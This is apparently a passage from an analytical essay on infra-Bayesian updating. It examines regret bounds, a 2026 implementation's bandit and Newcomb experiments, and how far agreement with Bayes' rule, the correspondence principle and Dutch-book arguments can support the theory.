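The rate of √T is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, and the special case does help prove this. In 2008 Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade proved that every learner for stochastic linear bandits has regret of at least order √T on some problem. Kosoy and Pathak transfer this bound by rewriting a stochastic linear bandit as one of their own problems. The outcome is the reward, a number from −1 to 1. For an unknown vector θ, the hypothesis allows every distribution whose mean is θ·x, the expected reward of arm x.

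These credal sets usually have many members, so this is not the singleton case. But all the members for a given arm have the same mean, so the arm's worst-case value equals its ordinary expected reward. The adversary may choose the stochastic bandit's own distribution in every round, in which case the learner sees exactly what it would have seen in the stochastic problem and has the same regret. A learner whose regret grew more slowly than √T on every robust problem would therefore do the same on every stochastic one, which Dani, Hayes and Kakade ruled out.

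Kosoy used the same inclusion in 2024. It implies that the average regret over a certain family of problems is at least n√N/2304, given arms in 2n dimensions and enough rounds. The inclusion cannot give the upper bound, because a method that learns single means might fail against an adversary with more freedom.

### Whether the proofs need the update rule

None of these learners performs an infra-Bayesian update. They have no off-event payoff, scales or constants. Each one still revises its view of which hypothesis is true, by narrowing a set, moving wealth between bettors or stretching an ellipsoid. The betting market comes closest to Bayes' rule, and its bound on prediction errors is close to the Bayesian bound, but it does not use the weights from the InfraBayes theorem.

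The conflict that the update was meant to resolve also does not arise in these problems. In a bandit, each hypothesis allows the adversary the same choices in every round, whatever happened before. An agent that knew the true hypothesis would plan to play the arm with the best worst-case value, and no observation would give it a reason to switch. In the robust decision processes, the learner picks a whole policy before each episode and is judged on that policy.

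This fits Kosoy's earlier doubt about whether learning guarantees need a good update rule. Her early work on learning algorithms pointed to credal sets defined by linear equations, a narrower class than the crisp infradistributions. However, she thought other parts of her theory might work better with the cohomogeneous class.

The theorems therefore support using credal sets as partial hypotheses and their worst-case values as a target for learning. They are not evidence for or against a-measures, which may still be useful when an observation would otherwise lead an agent to abandon its plan.

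### The 2026 implementation

The agent that Aryal and colleagues built and described in a workshop paper does use the infra-Bayesian update. They first ran it on four two-armed bandits, giving it a single a-measure with the same grid of hypotheses and uniform prior as a Bayesian agent. With matched random seeds, the two agents made identical choices and had identical regret. The algebra already entails this result, so the test checks only the code.

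In another experiment, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its expected payoff can fall short of the better arm's by up to 0.3 a round, compared with 0.5 for an agent committed to the first arm. Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents priors concentrated on single corners of this range, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing here, and they argue that it should not, because past outcomes don't help predict an adversary's next choice.

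In another test, the agent faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take an open box containing $1. Taking only the closed box is better when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%, and the agent chose correctly above and below that threshold. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to update, and each policy had a single distribution over outcomes. The result supports evaluating whole policies, which does not require credal sets.

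In the most informative experiment, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. The agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents in this table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

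| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

A Bayesian agent that explored by Thompson sampling (acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs) did little better with the wrong prior. Its median was 595.2.

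The infra-Bayesian agent thus avoids the damage from a badly wrong prior, but does no better than a Bayesian agent with a correct one. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 in expectation, while avoiding the better arm in a safe world loses 0.4. With these losses, a Bayesian who knew which arm looked better would avoid it whenever the probability of a risky world was above 4%, so a prior of one half would have produced much the same caution. Aryal and colleagues did not compare their agent with one that conditions every distribution separately, so the experiment also does not show that the infra-Bayesian update was responsible for the agent's performance.

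They note that their regret bounds remain linear, and the mostly safe worlds show why. The median regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. That arm gives the same reward in safe and risky worlds, so the agent never learns from pulling it which kind of world it is in. The agent loses almost nothing relative to the worst-case value of its single broad hypothesis. If "the world is safe" had been a separate hypothesis, low regret in Kosoy's sense would have required the agent to try the suspect arm often enough to find out.

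## What agreement with an older theory can show

Aryal and colleagues call the recovery of Bayes' rule "an important sanity check" on both infra-Bayesianism and their program. They also say it confirms that the framework "generalizes rather than replaces" classical reasoning. Kosoy and Appel also called it a sanity check when they first derived it. Failing a sanity check can reveal a mistake, but whether passing one is also a reason to adopt a rule depends on which other rules would pass.

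### Three meanings of "conservative"

Writers often call a new theory conservative if it agrees with its predecessor wherever both apply. Infra-Bayesianism is conservative in this sense, because an infradistribution with one minimal point gives every act the same value as the distribution it represents, before and after an observation.

Logicians use the word more strictly. A conservative extension proves everything the older theory proves, but no new statements in the older theory's vocabulary. Hosni (2012), in *Towards a Bayesian Theory of Second-Order Uncertainty*, gives the example of S4, a logic that adds "necessarily" to classical logic. S4 proves many new formulas, but all of them contain the new symbol.

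Whether infra-Bayesianism meets this standard depends on how the old vocabulary is translated. It meets the standard if "probability distribution" becomes "infradistribution with one minimal point", because these are the same objects and any theorem about them was already a theorem of probability theory. But if "expected value" becomes h for every belief, old theorems fail, since the values of a bet and its opposite need no longer add up to 1. Under that translation, infra-Bayesianism is a weaker theory than probability theory, so it isn't an extension of it.

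Hosni uses "conservative" more loosely, for any change that extends classical rules without rejecting them. His main example is defeasible logic, which lets a reasoner conclude that a bird flies and withdraw that conclusion after learning that the bird is a penguin. Defeasible logic allows new conclusions in the old vocabulary, so it is not a conservative extension in the strict sense.

"Conservative" can also mean cautious in choice. Hosni describes a bookmaker who will pay 0.5 for a bet against an event but charges 1 for a bet on it, where each bet returns 1 if it wins. Buying the first bet for 0.5 has the same consequences as selling the second for 0.5, so charging 1 gives the bookmaker no extra protection. Hosni calls such odds "unnecessarily conservative". Lower expectations from a credal set never have this defect, but choosing by them is still cautious. In Aryal and colleagues' mostly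 safe worlds, for example, caution left the infra-Bayesian agent with much more regret than the Bayesian. With a single distribution, the infra-Bayesian agent is no more cautious than a Bayesian. But agreement with Bayes in that case does not imply caution with larger sets, since the less pessimistic rules of Hurwicz and Levi also agree with Bayes when there is only one distribution.

### What the sanity check can catch

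A rule generalises conditioning only if it reduces to it, so failing this check would show that infra-Bayesian updating is not a generalisation. The check can also reveal errors in a derivation or a program. Suppose a programmer forgets to subtract h(0★g) from both parts of the update formula. With P1, the observation "not green" and g = 1, the program would value a bet on red at 0.7 instead of 0.25. With g = 0, the missing term is 0, so the faulty program would give the right answer. Someone running the check should therefore try several values of the off-event payoff g.

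The check cannot detect mistakes in how a program combines distributions. Aryal and colleagues note that taking the minimum over a-measures has no effect in their comparison with a Bayesian agent, because the infra-Bayesian agent has only one a-measure. A program that took the maximum instead, or normalised each a-measure separately, would have matched the Bayesian agent just as well.

Their bandit with changing probabilities would not have exposed the first of these mistakes either. The second arm has both the higher minimum and the higher maximum, so an agent that looked only at the best case would also choose it. The experiment with the trapped arm would have exposed the mistake, because such an agent would assume the world was safe and pull that arm.

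### The correspondence principle in physics

Some philosophers of science have claimed more for agreement with an older theory. In 1971, Heinz Post argued for his General Correspondence Principle. *On correspondence* (Hartmann, 2002) explains that, under this principle, a new theory should "degenerate" into its predecessor under the conditions in which tests had confirmed the predecessor well. Special relativity does this for kinetic energy. Its formula equals the classical ½mv² multiplied by (1 + ¾(v/c)² plus smaller terms), where c is the speed of light. At a tenth of c, the two formulas differ by less than 1%.

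Post based the principle on about 300 years of physics and chemistry. He also meant it as a rule for scientists, and said theories that failed it belonged in the "wastepaper basket". He found one clear exception, quantum mechanics, which does not strictly reduce to classical mechanics. He attributed this to the supposed incompleteness of quantum mechanics and kept his principle.

His critics doubt that the history is so tidy. Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan argued that new theories sometimes lose explanations that the old ones provided. Hans Radder pointed out that some equations of a new theory have no counterpart in the old one. For example, E = mc² for a particle at rest does not change at low speeds, but no equation of classical mechanics corresponds to it. In *Heuristics and the generalized correspondence principle* (1991), he concludes that the principle needs qualification and has a limited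 scope.

Hartmann adds that theories can agree in several ways, some of them weak. Quantum mechanics and Niels Bohr's early model of the atom give approximately the same spectrum for hydrogen, although they start from very different assumptions. Hartmann considers such numerical agreement weak, partly because one can check it only after building the new theory. But he cites Noretta Koertge's view that agreement with a largely successful older theory can give a new theory some prior plausibility.

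Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, denies that anyone has adequately justified treating the principle as a rule. One proposed justification is that scientists should not discard well-confirmed information. Shaffer replies that scientific concepts change, so the equations are often all that survives. Evidence confirms an equation together with the meanings of its terms, not the symbols alone.

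Shaffer's point applies to the InfraBayes theorem, which keeps the form of Bayes' rule but replaces the observation's probability with P_g(Z). When each hypothesis is a single distribution, P_g(Z) equals that probability, and the usual reasons for Bayes' rule apply. When hypotheses are larger sets of distributions, the formula looks the same but needs its own justification.

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how to reason and choose, so a principle from mathematics may suit it better than one from physics. *Is Bohr's Correspondence Principle just Hankel's Principle of Permanence?* (2023) argues that Bohr based part of his correspondence principle on a principle Hermann Hankel had stated for mathematics. Hankel's idea was that mathematicians should keep as many of the old laws as they can when they extend arithmetic to new kinds of number.

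Bayesian conditioning satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, but no update of C can. Someone who wants to preserve as much of Bayesian theory as possible therefore still has to decide which of the two properties matters more.

### A useless rule that passes

An update rule can match Bayesian conditioning whenever the credal set has one member and still be a bad rule. For example, a rule we can call the erasing rule conditions a single distribution in the usual way, but replaces any set with more than one member with the set of all distributions that give the observed event probability 1.

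An agent that believes P1 and follows the erasing rule responds to learning "not green" exactly as Bayes' rule requires. But an agent with C that follows the same rule ends up with every distribution over red and blue, so it values a bet on either colour at 0 and would give up the bet on blue for a sure 0.01. Before the draw, if green paid nothing, the plan to bet on blue guaranteed an expected payoff of 0.2, while the plan to take 0.01 guaranteed only 0.004.

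The erasing rule is conservative in all three senses. It gives the same result as Bayesian conditioning for single distributions, adds no theorems about them, and is as cautious as possible about everything else.

A stricter test than agreement at a single point would require an update to approach conditioning as the credal set shrinks, just as relativity approaches classical mechanics as speeds fall. Let N be the set of all mixtures of P1 and the nearby distribution (0.105, 0.299, 0.596), which is 99% P1 and 1% P2. The table gives the values of bets on red and blue, in that order, after "not green".

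| Update | P1 alone | N | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing rule | 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Full Bayesian | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.740 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Maximum-likelihood | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Infra-Bayesian, g = 0 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.748 | 0.25, 0.5 |
| Infra-Bayesian, g = 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.257, 0.740 | 0.625, 0.25 |

The erasing rule fails this stricter test, because the slightest doubt about P1 erases all the agent's beliefs. The other rules pass. For N, their values are within about 0.01 of the Bayesian ones, and the gap goes to zero as the set shrinks further. They differ substantially from one another only for C, where Bayes' rule gives no value.

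### How passing affects the odds

Bayes' theorem makes the point general. Let A and B be the claims that two particular rules are the correct way to update a credal set. Let T be the claim that the correct way, whatever it is, agrees with conditioning when the set has one member. For someone who comes to accept T,

P(A | T) / P(B | T) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(T | A) / P(T | B)].

If both rules reduce to conditioning, then A and B each imply T. Both probabilities in the last fraction are then 1, so the odds between the rules don't change.

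Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.2 for the infra-Bayesian update, 0.2 for full Bayesian updating, 0.1 for the maximum-likelihood rule, and 0.5 for rules that contradict Bayes. Accepting T rules out the last group and doubles the other probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The infra-Bayesian update is now twice as probable, but its odds against each of the other two remaining rules are unchanged.

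The erasing rule's probability would double too, but it would stay low because nobody found the rule plausible initially. The rule needs a separate clause for sets with one member, whereas the infra-Bayesian update uses one formula throughout, and the off-event payoff cancels when there is a single distribution. Koertge's remark about prior plausibility applies here. But full Bayesian updating also uses one formula throughout, so this advantage does not distinguish it from the infra-Bayesian update.

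An argument can change the odds between serious rivals only if some of them violate its premises. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2026) provides an example from a related theory. It represents uncertainty with a possibility function, which gives each option a number from 0 to 1, with at least one option at 1. An event's possibility is the largest possibility among its options, whereas its probability would be the sum of their probabilities. To update, one multiplies each option's possibility by its likelihood and divides by the largest product. If red has possibility 0.5 and blue 1, and a witness who is right with probability 0.9 says "red", the products are 0.45 and 0.1, so the new possibilities are 1 for red and about 0.22 for blue.

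The formula resembles Bayes' rule, but Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif justify it independently of that resemblance, deriving it once from a principle that information should be conserved and again from a set of axioms. Anyone who prefers a different update has to reject a premise in each derivation.

### What each correspondence brings with it

By this measure, the reduction to Bayes' rule is the weakest of the correspondences between infra-Bayesianism and older theories, because it excludes only update rules that contradict Bayes.

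An agent with a crisp infradistribution chooses by maxmin expected utility, so anyone who accepts Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for that rule has a reason to choose as the agent does. In the ball example, the axioms also rule out the decision rules of Hurwicz and Levi, which the reduction to expected utility could not do.

Objections to the axioms also apply to a theory that relies on them. Hosni questions a thought experiment that Schmeidler uses to support uncertainty aversion. In it, a person prefers tossing their own coin, which has never seemed unfair, to tossing a stranger's. Hosni argues that if the person distrusts the stranger, a full description of the problem should include this, and the preference is then unsurprising. If the description leaves it out, the person has no reason to prefer either coin. He also cites an experiment by Ken Binmore and co-authors that casts doubt on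 how widespread ambiguity aversion is. A defender can answer that the axioms are about how people should choose, but then the defender has to support them with argument instead of evidence about how people do choose.

The match also covers only choices made before an observation. An agent that planned to use the erasing rule would make the same choices at that stage, so the match is not evidence for any particular update rule.

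The equivalence with the 1993 rule does bear on updating, because that rule has a behavioural justification. After an observation, the agent should rank acts as it ranked them before, when they all gave the same payoff outside the observed event. For C, none of the rival updates in the table satisfies this for any off-event payoff from 0 to 1. Under the maximum-likelihood rule, for example, the agent prefers a bet on red to a sure 0.7 after "not green", but before the draw it preferred the sure 0.7, whatever payoff both acts gave for a green ball.

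That justification, if convincing, is a reason to choose the infra-Bayesian update over those rivals. But anyone who thinks that choices should ignore what can no longer happen has a reason to reject the update, at least when g depends on the agent's plan. The justification comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler and supports their own rule equally well. The more closely the two rules match, the less is new in how the infra-Bayesian update ranks acts. Kosoy and Appel still contribute the a-measures that represent this ranking and the use of the update in learning.

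### If Bayes is not the right standard

All this assumes that Bayes' rule is correct where it applies. Gilboa argues that rationality does not require people to be Bayesians, so one may question whether agreement with Bayes' rule supports a newer theory.

Gilboa mainly questions whether a person should always have a single probability distribution. The reduction is only about what to do when a person has one. Someone can agree with Gilboa that the evidence often does not single out a distribution and still use Bayes' rule whenever it does.

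Hosni supports this reply by asking in what context the arguments for Bayesian theory work. Bruno de Finetti imagined a bookmaker who must quote one price for every bet and accept either side of it. The bookmaker avoids a guaranteed loss if and only if the prices follow the laws of probability. Similar reasoning supports conditioning. Suppose a bookmaker who believes P1 pays a customer 0.3, instead of 0.25, for a bet on red that is called off and refunded if the ball is green. The customer can then buy an ordinary bet on red from the bookmaker for 0.1 and sell the bookmaker, for 0.12, a bet that pays 0.3 if the ball is not green. The bookmaker loses 0.02 whatever colour comes up. If the price is below 0.25, the bookmaker loses to a customer who takes the opposite side.

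This argument does not assume that Bayesian conditioning is correct, so it gives even a doubter a reason to want the usual answer when each bet has a single price. The infra-Bayesian update gives that answer.

Hosni then considers a bookmaker who wants a profit and, like the trader in Walley's theory, may buy at one price and sell at a higher one. De Finetti's theory is the special case where the two prices are equal. The argument for conditioning is much weaker in this setting. A bookmaker with the credal set C can pay anything up to 0.75 for the same bet on red without facing a certain loss. All the values for red under C in the table, from 0 to 0.75, are within this limit, so the argument that supports Bayes' rule for one distribution does not determine which generalisation of the rule to use.

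De Finetti would not have accepted the extension. Hosni quotes him as ruling out "I do not know" as an answer to a question about probability, which makes every belief a single distribution. For a Bayesian who holds this view, the reduction shows that infra-Bayesian updating agrees with conditioning in the only case they recognize. Savage was more open to the extension, and in a footnote to the second edition of his book he called it "tempting" to represent an unsure person by a set of probability measures.

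Other critics reject the Bayesian standard even when the probabilities are known. Gilboa notes that Maurice Allais, and later Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, attacked the way expected utility weights outcomes by given probabilities. Savage himself first made the choices that Allais's examples were designed to produce, then decided they were mistakes and changed them. Someone who finds those choices reasonable will count the reduction to expected utility against infra-Bayesianism, because it means that infra-Bayesianism also rules them out when there is only one distribution.

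The infra-Bayesian update can also be correct only if T is true, so someone who gives T a probability of 0.2 cannot consistently give the update a higher probability of being correct.
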